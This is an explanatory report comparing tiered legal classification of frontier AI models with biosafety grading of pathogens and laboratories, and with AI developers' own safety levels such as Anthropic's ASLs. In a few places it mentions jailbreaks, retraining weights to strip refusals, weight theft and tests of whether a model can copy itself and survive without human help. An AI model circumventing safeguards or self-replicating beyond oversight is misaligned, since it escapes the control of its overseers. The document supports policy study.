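# Tiered classification of frontier AI models in law and regulation, 2023 to 2026

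## What does it mean to sort AI models into legal tiers?

A tiered AI law divides AI models, or the companies that build them, into legal categories and sets separate duties for each. Most AI software falls below the lowest category. The duties increase with each tier, from filing a report with a government office to submitting a model for official tests before release.

Officials began writing rules of this kind in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 that October, and the European Union's AI Act followed in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. In 2023 OpenAI was publicly asking for licensing of the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. But by mid-2026 the strictest state proposals had failed, and those that passed were modest and close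 to what the companies were already doing.

The usual reason for putting the most advanced models in a separate category is that nobody can list in advance what they will be able to do. Developers may not know a model's capabilities even after they have built it, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI. A law that lists specific dangerous uses will probably miss some.

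### The basic terms

These laws nearly always sort some kind of foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. This includes large language models but not a program trained only to find tumors in X-rays, however good it is. European law calls much the same thing a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a working test of more than 10^23 training operations plus the ability to generate language, images or video, though the Commission does not treat this as an absolute rule.

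"Frontier model" is a looser term. In conversation it means the best current models. A law needs a more definite meaning, because companies have to be able to tell whether it covers them. American drafters have therefore mostly tied the term to a number, usually 10^26 operations of training compute.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. A FLOP count is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The CSIS report, for example, spells out the abbreviation as operations per second. Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can measure it and can estimate it before training starts. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, though that doesn't show how well compute tracks risk.

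A tier is a legal category with its own duties, and a threshold is the measurable cutoff that places a model or developer in it. One tier may have several thresholds, such as one for compute and another for the company's revenue.

### Four parts of any scheme

Although their texts look very different, the schemes all specify what they classify, by what measure, which duties apply to each tier, and who may change the boundaries between tiers.

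Executive Order 14110 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models classify models, while the newer American laws and bills classify developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, two companies could train identical models above 10^26 operations and have different obligations, because the upper tiers depend on revenue and on spending on AI development. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the middle tier at revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A young company that trained such a model with less money would stay in the bottom tier.

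The measure can be an input to training, such as compute, cost or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It can also be the size of the company or a capability threshold, which is based on what the model can do. Executive Order 14110 included a capability definition covering models that could, among other things, substantially help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. Applying that definition takes judgment and testing, so the order also gave companies a compute figure to use until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement.

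Whether a law joins two measures with "or" or "and" can matter as much as the measures themselves. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was drafted both ways. The version that passed the state senate in May covered a model trained above 10^26 operations *or* one that could be expected to perform as well as a model of that size in 2024. This would have included efficient models trained on less compute. The final version covered only models trained above 10^26 operations *and* at a cost of more than $100 million, so it excluded models that passed the compute threshold but cost $100 million or less. *Legal Considerations* points out that the cost floor made no difference in the short run, since a training run of that size cost more than $100 million anyway. It would have started to exclude models later, as compute got cheaper.

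Governments also choose how far a compute threshold determines a model's tier. The threshold was the only criterion in the executive order's interim definition. Under the EU Act, exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier, and the Commission can also place models below that figure there.

The lightest duty is to report information to the government, which doesn't block any activity. Heavier duties require a company to publish and follow a safety framework (its written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk), or to pay for outside audits. The heaviest is licensing, where an authority must approve an activity before it begins. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, built its 2024 model bill around licenses and graded models by "concern levels". The nine laws, bills and voluntary codes that CSIS compared all include elements lighter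 than licensing, namely a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and some measures to reduce the risk. Duties often accumulate, so a company in a high tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers.

The last part, who may change the threshold, gets less attention than it should. A threshold set by statute has democratic legitimacy, but only another statute can change it. An agency can revise a threshold faster and with more expertise, but its decision is easier to challenge in court than a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that Congress write a general definition and an agency keep a detailed one up to date.

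Existing schemes differ in how easily their thresholds can be changed. Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK (2026), in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, observed that only new legislation can change the thresholds in the California and New York laws, whereas the EU's are more flexible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, falls somewhere in between. A Commerce Department official would review its thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to lower the threshold itself.

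A regulator may also have the power to change a threshold and not use it. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by itself, through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

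### Tiers of models and risk classes for uses

The EU AI Act's pyramid of risk classifies uses of AI, which is different from sorting models into tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Social scoring is in the unacceptable class, which is banned. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk, as are systems that score exams or decide who gets credit. A CV sorter is high-risk regardless of the size of the model it runs on.

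General-purpose models have their own chapter in the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system here is the finished product, and a model is the component inside it that predicts or generates. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a recruiter's software runs on a very large language model, the software falls under the high-risk rules, and the model's developer has separate duties under the general-purpose chapter.

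Readers can easily confuse "high-risk", which describes a use, with "systemic risk", which describes the upper tier of models. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while the high-risk rules, after a 2026 amendment, start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028.

### How to estimate training compute

Because so many thresholds use training compute, it helps to be able to work it out. For a language model of the standard design, the usual estimate is:

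training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training requires per parameter for each token, according to *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. In the forward pass, which processes the token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Training also requires a backward pass through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter. That pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds four and brings the total to six.

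Two invented models will serve as examples from here on.

- Model A has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Model B has 500 billion active parameters and 70 trillion training tokens: 6 × (500 × 10^9) × (70 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The figure of 500 billion for Model B counts only active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Many developers build large models as a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The formula leaves out the unused parameters because they do no arithmetic for that token. Model B might have several times 500 billion parameters in total.

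The dataset *Compute-intensive models* lists a real model between the two, Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024. Its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens work out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the peak. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about two months to train Model B and under two days to train Model A.

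The formula is only a starting point for the legal figure, which also depends on what computing the law counts. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, counts in principle everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the computing used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another model wrote), even for samples the developer discarded. Suppose one trillion of Model A's tokens were synthetic, the developer kept one sample in ten, and a model of the same size wrote them all. Generating text takes only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so those ten trillion tokens add 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22% of the basic estimate. The Commission excludes safety testing, research runs that served only to inform staff, and the training of a parent model in distillation (training one model to imitate another).

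These compute figures are inexact. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so an estimate for Model B could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.7 × 10^26. Estimates made outside the company are much less precise. Epoch AI gives a range of a factor of three in either direction for entries it labels "confident", and a factor of about 31 for those it labels "speculative", for which its example is GPT-4. When a developer publishes nothing, an outsider often can't tell which side of a threshold the model is on, and a regulator depends heavily on what the developer reports to it.

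### The main schemes

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the furthest along in enforcement. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

Washington has only proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want mandatory testing at the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also bar some state AI laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). They then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No AI bill from that summer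 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

In the table, "compute" means training compute. An independent verification organization is a licensed outside body that judges whether a developer's risk measures are adequate.

| Scheme | Date | Measure | Tiers | Heaviest duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Compute above 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | 1 | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
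| Center for AI Policy model bill | 2024 | Compute and capability | 4 | License | Never enacted |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Compute above 10^26 and cost above $100 million | 1 | Ability to shut the model down fully | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | Capability, presumed above 10^25 | 2 | Risk assessment, risk reduction and model security | Enforceable since August 2026 |
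| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Compute above 10^26; revenue for the upper tier | 2 | Published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Compute | 1 | Government testing before release | Not enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Compute above 10^26; revenue for the upper tier | 2 | Published safety framework | Takes effect January 2027 |
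| Great American AI Act | 2026 | Compute; developer's size for the upper tier | 2 | Independent verification | Discussion draft |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Compute above 10^26; revenue for the upper tier | 2 | Yearly outside audit, from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Compute above 10^26; revenue and AI spending for the upper tiers | 3 | Ongoing review by an independent verification organization | Not on the House floor by mid-September 2026 |

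## How does biosafety law grade germs and laboratories?

In the United States, biosafety is governed by several instruments. Risk groups grade germs, biosafety levels grade laboratories, and the select agent rules control who may hold the most dangerous agents. Only the select agent rules are legally binding on everyone. Writers who want graded rules for AI often cite biosafety, and Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on it, but these writers tend to describe it as a single four-level scale.

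Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes four risk groups based on the World Health Organization's. Group 1 organisms are very unlikely to cause human disease. Group 2 organisms can make people ill but are unlikely to spread in the community. Group 3 organisms cause severe disease and seriously endanger laboratory workers. Group 4 organisms cause severe disease, may also spread widely, and usually have no effective vaccine or treatment. None of the definitions covers what a terrorist could do with the organism.

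Biosafety levels cover the building, the equipment and the working practices. At level 1 a student can work at an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access and a ventilated cabinet for any step that might throw droplets into the air. A level 3 laboratory draws air inward, and staff handle live cultures only inside cabinets. At level 4 they wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves fixed to a sealed cabinet. The level usually matches the germ's risk group, but it also depends on the work. Growing a large culture calls for more containment than examining a patient's blood sample.

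The biosafety levels come from a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Its foreword describes it as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". The American risk groups are in an appendix to the *NIH Guidelines*, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In a table of proposed changes, NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as a condition of funding. An institution that takes no NIH money can choose whether to follow them.

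European law is stricter because Directive 2000/54/EC, which protects workers from biological agents, makes the grades for both agents and laboratories binding through the national law of each member state. An annex sorts agents into groups 2, 3 and 4, and a laboratory that handles a group 3 agent must use at least containment level 3. The employer must also notify the national authority before using such agents for the first time. If an agent could belong to either of two groups, the higher one applies.

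The directive covers infection at work but not theft, and countries differ on security. France has very strict rules backed by judicial sanctions, according to *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*. Germany passed no new biosecurity law after the 2001 anthrax attacks and relied on its existing biosafety statutes, the oldest from 1900, according to Morse.

### The select agent rules

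In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a fake letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection that supplies laboratories. No American law banned possession of the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress passed a law the next year, and from 1997 anyone who shipped or received certain agents had to register with the CDC.

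After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the bacterium. CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that held it without sending or receiving any did not have to register. In 2002 Congress extended the rules to cover possession.

The current list in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (Part 73 of Title 42 of the federal regulations) has 44 entries, including ricin, Lassa fever virus and smallpox. Parallel Department of Agriculture rules cover threats to animals and plants. This is a full licensing system, in which nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, apart from narrow exemptions such as the one for diagnostic laboratories. A certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. Everyone must pass a security check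 by the Attorney General before getting access. CDC or its agricultural counterpart must approve transfers in advance, and federal inspectors can arrive without notice.

The regulations require only that a laboratory's procedures be sufficient to contain the agent, and they direct the laboratory to "consider" the CDC manual and the *NIH Guidelines*. So biosafety levels, the part of the system that AI developers borrowed, are advisory even for smallpox and plague.

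At first the same controls applied to every agent on the list. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended that the government shorten the list or grade it, because the rules hindered legitimate research on the less dangerous agents. President Obama's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) then called for security in proportion to risk and less interference with legitimate work. A panel of federal experts scored 82 agents and toxins against 20 criteria, as Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported. The result was Tier 1, a subset under stricter controls, which CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) added to the regulations. Thirteen of the 44 entries in Part 73 are now in Tier 1.

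Besides its ordinary duties, a Tier 1 laboratory must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. It needs three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm, and either a security response within 15 minutes or barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until help comes. It must also brief staff every year on insider threats. The emphasis on insiders reflects the Justice Department's conclusion that the anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory. Further requirements for smallpox include a fourth barrier, on-site guards, and Top Secret clearance for anyone who works with the virus unescorted.

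### One germ in all three systems

*Brucella melitensis* is a bacterium that people usually catch from goats, sheep or raw milk. It causes a long, recurring fever but seldom kills, and it belongs to risk group 3. Its recommended biosafety level depends on the task. The CDC manual recommends level 2 for routine work on patients' samples and level 3 for cultures. Until January 2025 it was also a select agent, though not in Tier 1, so a laboratory that grew it needed a federal certificate and security checks for its staff.

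The government then took *Brucella* off the list. The Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) noted that the recommended biosafety levels stayed the same. A careful laboratory still grows the bacterium in a level 3 room, but it no longer needs the certificate. Officials had changed their minds about whether the security controls justified the burden on research, though the bacterium was no safer than before.

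For other organisms, too, the grades can diverge widely. The risk groups here come from Morse's table, and the legal status from the current regulations.

| Organism | Risk group | Status under the select agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| *Clostridium botulinum* (botulism) | 2 | Tier 1 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | 3 | Not on the list |
| *Brucella melitensis* | 3 | On the list until January 2025 |
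| *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax) | 3 | Tier 1 |
| Lassa virus | 4 | On the list, outside Tier 1 |
| Ebola virus | 4 | Tier 1 |

A single scale could not have placed both tuberculosis and botulism correctly. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year but would make a poor weapon. Botulism does not spread from person to person, so the bacterium that causes it stays in group 2, but its toxin is among the most poisonous substances known.

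### Changing the list

The 1996 law gave three criteria for listing a human pathogen: its effect on health, how contagious it is and by what route, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. For animal and plant diseases, officials also consider the effect on production and trade. According to APHIS, in the latest review they also considered whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research on it.

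The agencies must review and republish the list every two years, according to the Department of Agriculture's final rule in the Federal Register (2024), but the reviews can take much longer. The changes that took effect on 16 January 2025 followed an advance notice in 2020 and a formal proposal in January 2024. SARS broke out in 2003, but CDC did not list the virus until 2012. The agency acted faster in November 2021, when it listed laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses less than two years after Covid-19 appeared.

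In 2025 the two departments removed five agents from the list and moved Nipah virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation, up to Tier 1. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced the removal of three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks maize and sugar cane. CDC had proposed the Nipah change in the Federal Register a year earlier. APHIS justified the removals by saying that the controls, though effective, limited the amount and type of research into treatments.

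In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover nearly all research on biohazards, including unmodified germs. Local committees could delegate review of low-risk work to a few members, but NIH would have to approve the first request to lower containment for a group 3 or group 4 agent. Compliance would still be a condition of funding. The comment period closed on 19 October.

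### Effects on research

Before the rules took effect, officials expected them to cover more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year, according to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. By the end of 2012, only a little over 400 facilities were registered. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman suggested that some laboratories may have destroyed their collections to avoid registering, but nobody has good figures on that, and the forecast may have been too high.

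Dias and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of research output, and Morse summarizes their results. They compared the number of papers published per million dollars of research funding before and after 2002. Output fell from 17 papers to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. It also fell from 26 to 17 for their control, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover.

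Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. Cost per paper rose about 5.7-fold for anthrax and 2.3-fold for Ebola, but it also rose 1.5-fold for *Klebsiella*, the control. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules may not account for all of that increase. The anthrax attacks led to new regulation and a surge of funding at the same time, and Morse points out that the study did not allow for the kind of research the money paid for or for the high cost of animal experiments at levels 3 and 4. Morse, however, worked at CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework.

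The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002. More institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many soon left. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, researchers said that partnerships had survived but that sending samples, especially abroad, had become slow and tedious.

In a survey conducted in 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% still agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Both surveys relied on self-reports and could easily have missed scientists who had already given up the work.

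Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, used a stronger design to study ordinary laboratory safety at the University of California, which tightened its rules after a research assistant died in 2008. They compared laboratories that handle chemicals and biological materials with ones that do only theory or computing, and found no significant difference in how the two groups' publication rates changed. The laboratories that had been the heaviest users of dangerous compounds did cut back on flammable and unfamiliar ones. The publication finding suggests that safety rules need not reduce output, but the California rules involved no federal certificates or background checks.

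It is much harder to say whether the select agent rules prevent attacks. Laboratories filed 727 reports of theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010. None involved a theft, and 639 were releases. Among 3,412 transfers, investigators confirmed one loss in shipment. There are no comparable figures from before the rules. Many select agents also occur in nature, where a person with some training could collect them without access to a registered laboratory.

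### Organisms that are not on any list

A list of named organisms works best when species don't change. The National Academies report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) warned that natural variation and deliberate genetic modification make it unclear what any such list covers. Someone might make an unlisted virus dangerous without ever possessing a select agent. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal review, criticizes the rules for covering whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern.

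The regulations still cover a listed agent after genetic modification. They also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or the active form of a listed toxin. Some experiments need advance approval, such as making an agent resistant to a drug when that could make disease harder to control. The entry for SARS hybrids defines them by how they are made. Weakened strains can get an exemption, but they lose it if any manipulation restores their virulence.

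CDC has applied that last rule to Candid No. 1, a vaccine strain of the Junín virus, which causes a severe hemorrhagic fever. CDC had exempted this weakened strain, but two mutations in the virus's outer protein turned out to make it more dangerous. A version with either mutation is now a select agent, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024). But nearly all these provisions start from a listed agent, so they do little about a dangerous organism that someone builds from an unlisted one.

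Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced oversight that Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes as built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. The new policy is meant to work without such a list and instead names seven outcomes, among them making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one.

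The government will not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. An independent federal body must first review work that might "potentially" do so. Before applying for funding, scientists must classify their own projects by asking whether relevant experts would consider the outcome more than trivially likely. Scientists who break the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. Purely computational work is mostly exempt. The select agent rules also remain in force.

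This closes much of the gap for unlisted organisms, at least where federal money is involved, but makes the boundary less clear. Some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A scientist can look up whether Lassa virus is on a list, but it is much harder to know in advance whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". Risk groups have a similar weakness, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asks whether they are still a useful baseline when researchers modify the organism.

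### How well the analogy fits AI

Regulators can grade most germs because doctors and biologists have studied them for decades, but a new AI model has no such record. A developer may need to know a model's legal tier before or during training, when there is no finished model to test. The closest biological parallel is therefore the July 2026 policy, under which scientists predict the result of an experiment, rather than the four levels. The European rule for doubtful cases would also be easy to apply to AI. If the evidence left a model between two tiers, it would go in the higher one until someone had tested it.

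Germs mutate, but a vial of plague in a freezer will be about as dangerous next year as it is today, whereas an AI model can change in an afternoon. Its developer can connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer on each question, and anyone who has the weights (the model's trained parameters) can train it further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Suppose someone trains Model A, the 70-billion-parameter example from the first section, on one billion extra tokens. That takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifteen-thousandth of the original training compute. The total is practically unchanged, so a compute threshold would leave the model in the same tier even if it had become much more dangerous.

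A small change was enough to bring the exempt Junín vaccine strain back under the rules, and AI law could treat altered models the same way. Such a rule would be harder to enforce for AI. CDC could name the exact mutations to look for, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and find a dangerous capability with that precision, so a regulator would have to retest the model after each significant change.

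The comparison is weakest on containment, because biosafety levels exist to keep organisms inside a room, while AI companies train models to sell access to them. It works much better for theft. A company can guard model weights roughly as a laboratory guards a Tier 1 agent, with vetted staff, several barriers and records of access. However, a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

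Biosafety law also offers little support for tiers based on company size. The extra duties for plague bacteria apply to anyone who holds them, so a small college has the same Tier 1 duties as a large drug company. The numerical thresholds in the regulations depend on the hazard. A researcher may keep up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, because botulinum is much more poisonous. A single threshold of 10^26 operations for every kind of model is more like one weight limit for all toxins. Executive Order 14110 came somewhat closer to the biological approach by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

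## How do AI developers' own safety levels work?

A developer safety level is a grade in a company's own policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards the company promises to have ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known set in September 2023, a month before Executive Order 14110. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) called the grades AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and compared them to biosafety levels. It acknowledged that the comparison was weak in one respect, because biologists wrote the rules for their highest level to handle viruses that already existed, while the higher ASLs were for models that nobody had built.

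| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Safeguards on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly nothing catastrophic (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Keeps out opportunistic thieves | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, a way to report problems |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed, and states would need to spend heavily | Automated detection of misuse, time limits for responding to jailbreaks, attacks by expert testers |
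| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model | | |

A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean a model directly causing something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reached ASL-3 if it made deliberate mass harm substantially easier than search engines and textbooks did, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that a program would need to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic also counted abilities that a model would gain from further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. This covers small retraining runs that a compute threshold misses. For Model A, 1% of the training compute is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 150 times the small retraining run in the previous section.

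Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both if its models improved faster than its safeguards. It had to have the security measures ready before training an ASL-3 model and the safeguards on use ready before releasing one. It also promised to measure a model's risk without counting what other companies' models could already do, because otherwise developers could all justify lower standards by pointing to one another.

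The pause rule worked only if Anthropic noticed a dangerous model in time, so it planned to test every three months, with a margin of six times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). For Model A, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the tests would have had to show that a model at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would stay below ASL-3.

After a year, Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure because the science of testing could not support so precise a number, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

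### The first revisions

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy used "ASL" to mean only a set of safeguards, no longer a class of models. It listed separate capability thresholds, each with its own required safeguards, and added one for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The ability to self-replicate no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically but led to more testing, because Anthropic had decided that the early form of this ability did not justify such strict measures. Staff also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and had to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was still far enough from a threshold.

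In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. It had found that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels.

### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stricter level as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

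Anthropic (2026) later explained why testing had not settled such questions. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results are ready.

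Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. Classifiers, separate models trained to spot dangerous content, would check prompts and answers in real time. A model that needs little compute would scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Vetted partners could apply for looser settings, and a response team would patch new jailbreaks. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access, make that access temporary, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

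Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers its security standard had to withstand. Previously the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that a would-be weapon maker was more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. That argument is reasonable for this particular threat, but the Tier 1 rules for pathogens take the opposite approach and concentrate on insiders. The timing also meant that Anthropic had an easier standard to meet for the release.

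Anthropic says that the need to comply with ASL-3 led it to develop better classifiers. This is the best evidence that a developer's own safety levels can change its behavior, though it comes from the company itself. In August 2026, Anthropic also disclosed a problem with its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name.

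### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At first, OpenAI graded models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and would release a model only if it graded medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025 it cut the grades to two. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

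The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which the first version had graded. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause biological harm.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Its Critical Capability Levels mark the points at which a model, without further safeguards, might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each area, such as cyberattacks or AI research, has its own levels, and in September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. Testers check whether a model has reached an alert threshold, set below the critical level to give the company time to prepare. A model might need stronger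 security because of one ability and stricter limits on use because of another, but it gets no overall grade.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

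### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic took a similar step in February 2026 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It said it made the change because the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected and the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. It also doubted that one company could meet the requirements of the higher levels. It cited the top security level defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND itself considered impossible at present. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

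Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective 8 July 2026, is in force. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, as late as mid-November, the newest dated entry on the company's policy page was its August risk report. The policy still uses ASLs, but only as names for the safeguards on existing models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic sorted its models into those under ASL-2 protections and those under ASL-3 protections. For future capabilities, the policy has no levels and is instead framed around the argument a developer should be able to make that its models are safe.

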